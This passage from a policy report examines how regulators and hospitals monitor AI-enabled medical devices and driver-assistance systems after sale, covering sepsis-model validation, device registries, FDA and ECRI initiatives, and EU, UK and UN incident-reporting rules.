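The best-known check of this kind examined a program made by Epic that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the program's warnings with later diagnoses at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. The researchers checked the program once rather than monitoring it continuously, and they measured wrong outputs, not harm to patients.

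The work need not take much expert time at a large hospital. Suppose a program reads 10,000 head scans a year, misses 50 of 500 bleeds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,500 scans. If the radiologists are always right, they will disagree with the program on 525 scans. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 44 hours a year. But a hospital may use dozens of AI programs. Smaller, rural and safety-net hospitals may also lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems, the American Hospital Association warns, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight*.

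Looking only at disagreements also misses some errors. If the program misses a bleed and the radiologist overlooks it too, perhaps because there was no alert, their answers agree. Someone therefore has to follow up a sample of the scans on which they agreed.

One hospital may also have too few patients to detect a problem quickly. Detecting a 20 percent rise in missed bleeds takes about 34,000 scans, or more than three years at 10,000 scans a year. Fifty hospitals of that size could detect the rise in about 25 days by pooling their results. They would still need to check each hospital's results separately, because a fault that affects one unusual scanner might not show up in the pooled average.

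### Registries and insurance claims

A registry collects the same information on every patient who has a certain procedure, including those who do well. Researchers can therefore calculate rates of harm and compare similar patients.

In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (2017), Frederic Resnic and colleagues used a national heart registry to monitor Mynx, a device that seals the artery after a procedure. Among 73,124 patients who received Mynx, 1.2 percent had a vascular complication, compared with 0.8 percent of similar patients who received other closure devices. A doctor who treated 250 patients a year would have seen three complications instead of two, and would have had no reason to suspect the device. The registry analysis produced its first alerts within 12 months of monitoring.

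Registries often lack data on patients after they leave the hospital, but insurance claims can provide it. Philip Goodney and colleagues linked a registry of blood vessel surgery to Medicare claims in *Use of linked registry claims data for long term surveillance of devices after endovascular abdominal aortic aneurysm repair* (2022). The registry showed which stent graft each patient received, and the claims showed who later needed another operation, even at a different hospital. Patients with an early version of Endologix's AFX graft had a 61 percent higher hazard of another operation than similar patients with other grafts (95 percent confidence interval 29 to 102 percent).

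The linked data showed the higher risk by mid-2013, about four years before American regulators issued their first warning. This is good evidence that linked data can reveal a problem before a system based on reports leads to action. However, the researchers were looking back at a product with a known problem, as in the MAUDE study of the Sprint Fidelis lead. Some adverse event reports may also have reached the FDA before 2013 without prompting a warning.

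The method depends on knowing which product each patient received. The FDA requires most devices to carry a unique device identifier, a code that identifies the model and can include the software version. American insurance claims generally record the procedure but not this code, so Goodney and colleagues needed the registry. Adding the code to claims would give researchers data on many more patients, but hospitals and insurers would have to change their billing systems.

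For AI software, the health record is probably a better place for the identifier than the insurance claim, because hospitals often have no separate charge for the software. Unlike an implant, which stays in the patient, a program that reads a scan may leave no trace in the patient's record. If each scan's record included the program's identifier and version, researchers could compare patients scanned before and after an update. They would still need the program's output to tell a wrong answer from a correct one that a doctor ignored.

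The United States has been trying to build a system of this kind since 2016, when the FDA funded a coordinating center for device data called NESTcc. The initial award was $3 million, according to Citeline's *MDIC Snags $3m For FDA Real-World Evidence Coordinating Center*. NESTcc later chose the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to partner on an active surveillance program meant to capture better data and detect possible safety signals. NESTcc does not appear to have published any case of the program finding a hazard in an AI-enabled device.

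### Data that cars send automatically

If cars transmit crash data automatically, a carmaker can learn of a crash even if no driver, lawyer or journalist contacts it. The extra cost of transmitting this data might have been modest for a carmaker such as Ford, which already collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise.

Tesla's late reports suggest that an automatic system can also stop working and miss crashes without anyone noticing. NHTSA or the carmaker could check for this by comparing the transmitted crashes with a sample of police records or insurance claims.

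Cars could also send the distance driven with the system on, but collecting more data reduces privacy, since records of a person's trips can reveal where they live and work. A regulator could avoid much of this privacy loss by asking for monthly totals for each model and software version rather than records of individual trips.

### The FDA's steps toward monitoring AI in use

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use and detect performance drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). According to Medical Device Network, the agency noted that tests on stored data or fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions.

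On August 18, 2026, the FDA announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, in which it also asks about monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supported the FDA's aim of ensuring safety but warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

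The FDA also gave Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The project covers a million exams at about $1.29 each, far less than a radiologist's review would cost. The main risk is that the models on the jury make the same mistakes as the model they are checking. The FDA and the University of Maryland will also develop ways to assess the reliability of AI devices before and after hospitals start using them, according to the university's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

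These steps could produce useful methods, but neither a request for comments nor a research contract requires any manufacturer or hospital to monitor a device.

### The ECRI project

ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, has an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in hospitals. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said at a conference on November 18, 2026, that ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help build the framework, which is meant to measure performance over time where clinicians use the devices, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3.

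*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a blog post by a doctor who researches health AI, describes 12 months of data collection from devices in use, public dashboards, and an advisory group of hospitals that ECRI will recruit until March 2027. If data collection starts only after recruitment ends, the first full year of results would arrive in spring 2028 at the earliest. Yesil calls the project a nationwide system that will monitor performance in real time, which goes further than Schabacker's description of a framework that hospitals will help to develop.

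The project could close two gaps by collecting data on patients who came to no harm and by pooling results from several hospitals to reveal smaller changes. Public dashboards would also let outsiders compare products. But hospitals that volunteer probably monitor their AI better than most, so the results might be too favorable.

ECRI has also extended its problem reporting network to AI. The network is free and confidential, and it accepts reports of near misses and of problems with tools that may not be medical devices, such as chatbots. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. The network covers some of the events that Part 803 leaves out, but staff still have to notice the error. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31 percent had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading,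 and 35 percent were unsure whether they had. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but this does not show how often the clinician catches a serious error. He urged hospitals to decide in advance who has authority to take a device offline. Without such a decision, a hospital might detect a fault quickly and still not prevent much harm.

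### The loss of AI specialists at the FDA

Analyzing performance data takes specialists, and the FDA lost many of them in 2025. A unit that assesses AI in medical imaging had grown to about 40 people by early that year. About 15 of them then left or lost their jobs during the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign, FDA insiders told Reuters, whose investigation appeared in Tuoi Tre News. Their work had included testing whether an AI model's performance got worse over time. Another unit, which wrote policy on digital health devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had since nearly doubled.

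Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the US health department, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product, that patient safety is its highest priority, and that it is still recruiting experts in AI and digital health. His reply is consistent with the former employees' account, since an agency can keep its standards and still have too few people to apply them thoroughly. Outside contracts may replace some of the lost expertise, but FDA staff still have to decide when a result justifies action against a company.

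### Proposals for new reporting duties

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report certain changes even if nobody has been hurt. A company would notify the FDA when it significantly updated a device's training data or substantially changed the conditions in which hospitals use the device. It would file at most once a quarter. The FDA would recommend benchmarks and performance measures after consulting industry. The reports would also assess performance in different demographic groups.

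These reports would help reveal faults that no single patient's case can show. If a company disclosed that it had started selling a program to hospitals with a very different mix of patients, the FDA could ask for accuracy figures from those hospitals. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of patients can change without the manufacturer knowing. The proposal therefore works best if hospitals also compare the program's outputs with later diagnoses.

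They also support putting labels like nutrition labels on AI devices, an idea from the legal scholar Sara Gerke. A label would show which groups of people the company trained and tested the program on. If the company had tested a program only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic in California that mostly treats young Black women would know to check the program before relying on it. A label is cheap and could prevent some misuse, but it cannot show that a program has become less accurate since the company wrote it.

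Their third proposal is independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths. ECRI's network already offers something similar to hospitals that ask for it, but it cannot force a manufacturer to hand over software or data.

Manufacturers object to new duties because of the burden. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade group AdvaMed urged the FDA to use companies' existing quality management systems rather than build a new framework for AI. Those systems already require companies to handle complaints, measure feedback and correct defective products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect and assess device logs and complaints.

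This objection is stronger for low-risk products than for diagnostic software. Complaint handling depends on someone complaining, and a clinician who does not notice that the software missed a bleed will not complain. If manufacturers already analyze device logs, as Olympus states, summarizing the results quarterly should not cost them much. The FDA's burden would also be manageable. Even if companies filed every quarter for all 1,614 entries on the AI list, the agency would receive about 6,500 reports a year, compared with over two million adverse event reports.

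Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. A description of new training data could help a competitor, and the FDA already redacts trade secrets from adverse event reports, so companies would probably try to keep much of a quarterly report private, as Tesla does with its accounts of crashes. Hospitals need error rates more than they need to know how a company trained its model, so the FDA could reduce the conflict by publishing error rates and the number of patients while keeping details of the training data confidential.

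The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to add details about AI-specific risks to its incident report form, because the existing form mainly sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, also supports more monitoring after sale. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), it argues that testing before sale is necessary but not sufficient for AI whose unpredictable behavior may take time to appear.

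### Device rules in the European Union and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. These deadlines are shorter than the FDA's usual 30 days, but they too start only when the manufacturer learns of the incident.

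Two other European duties address gaps in the American system. Under Article 88 of the regulation, a manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Under Article 86, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must prepare periodic safety reports that include sales, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. A regulator with these figures can calculate the rate of reported incidents as well as their number.

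The trend rule is of little use for a program that receives only one complaint a year, but it should work better for products that receive many. It also relies on the manufacturer to set the threshold for a significant increase and to do the analysis.

The EU is gradually introducing EUDAMED, a central database of medical devices. Four of its six modules, covering companies, device registration, certificates and market surveillance, became mandatory on May 28, 2026, but the module for incident reports did not. Outsiders can use EUDAMED to identify devices and manufacturers, but they cannot search individual incident reports as they can in MAUDE. National regulators publish field safety notices, which cover only problems that led a manufacturer to act.

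Great Britain introduced similar rules on June 16, 2025. They cut the general deadline for reporting serious incidents from 30 days to 15. They also require manufacturers to plan how they will monitor each device after sale, write periodic safety reports, and report trends. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. Britain's regulator publishes field safety notices, but the periodic safety reports are not a public dataset.

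Hugh Harvey, a doctor who writes about medical AI, notes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. He argues in *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) that this could benefit patients and developers, but only if regulators properly enforce and fund the monitoring. No published case yet appears to show that the European or British rules revealed a fault in an AI-enabled device earlier than American reporting would have.

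### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Article 73 sets a general limit of 15 days, with 10 days for a death and two days for certain other incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This threshold is higher than the one in the FDA's rules, which cover incidents where a device may have been a factor. Because it is hard to establish whether AI caused an incident, many cases could meet the FDA's threshold but not the EU's.

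Companies do not have to follow the rules for high-risk AI yet, because the European Parliament approved an amendment in June 2026 that postponed them, as described in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules for high-risk AI in fields such as employment start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on August 2, 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so companies should have little to report under it before those dates.

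One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly buy time.

Even after 2028, Article 73 may add little information about the products discussed here. As enacted in 2024, it requires reports about medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, because these devices already have their own incident rules. The Act also mostly leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws. According to *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026), the 2026 agreement aimed to remove more double regulation. Article 73 could be more useful for high-risk AI that has no other incident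 reporting system.

### UN Regulation 171

Many countries outside the United States approve cars under United Nations regulations before companies can sell them. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. Manufacturers must monitor these systems after sale, notify the approval authority of safety-critical events they learn of, and report regularly on how the systems operate. The authority therefore receives performance information throughout a system's life without first opening a defect investigation, as NHTSA must.

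The public may not see any of the reports from cars in use. The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under the regulation in April 2026, and Popa reports that the Dutch authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. If the authority treats reports from cars in use the same way, outside researchers will know less about FSD in Europe than in the United States, where Tesla's redacted reports disclose some details of each crash.

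### Which records outsiders can analyze

| System | Main deadlines | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| US device reports | 30 days for most manufacturer reports | Individual reports with written accounts |
| US crash order | 5 days for serious crashes | Individual reports, some with the account redacted |
| EU device rules | 2 to 15 days | Field safety notices and device registrations |
| British device rules | 2 to 15 days | Field safety notices |
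| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | No public incident reports yet |
| UN Regulation 171 | Notice of safety-critical events, then regular reports | No public database of reports |

The United States publishes the most detailed records, so most independent research on harm from these products uses American data. Those reports come without a measure of how much the products are used. Australia also publishes individual reports on medical devices. European regulators can obtain estimates of how much people use a medical device, which could help turn reports into rates, but they do not publish these estimates alongside incident reports, so only regulators and manufacturers have them.
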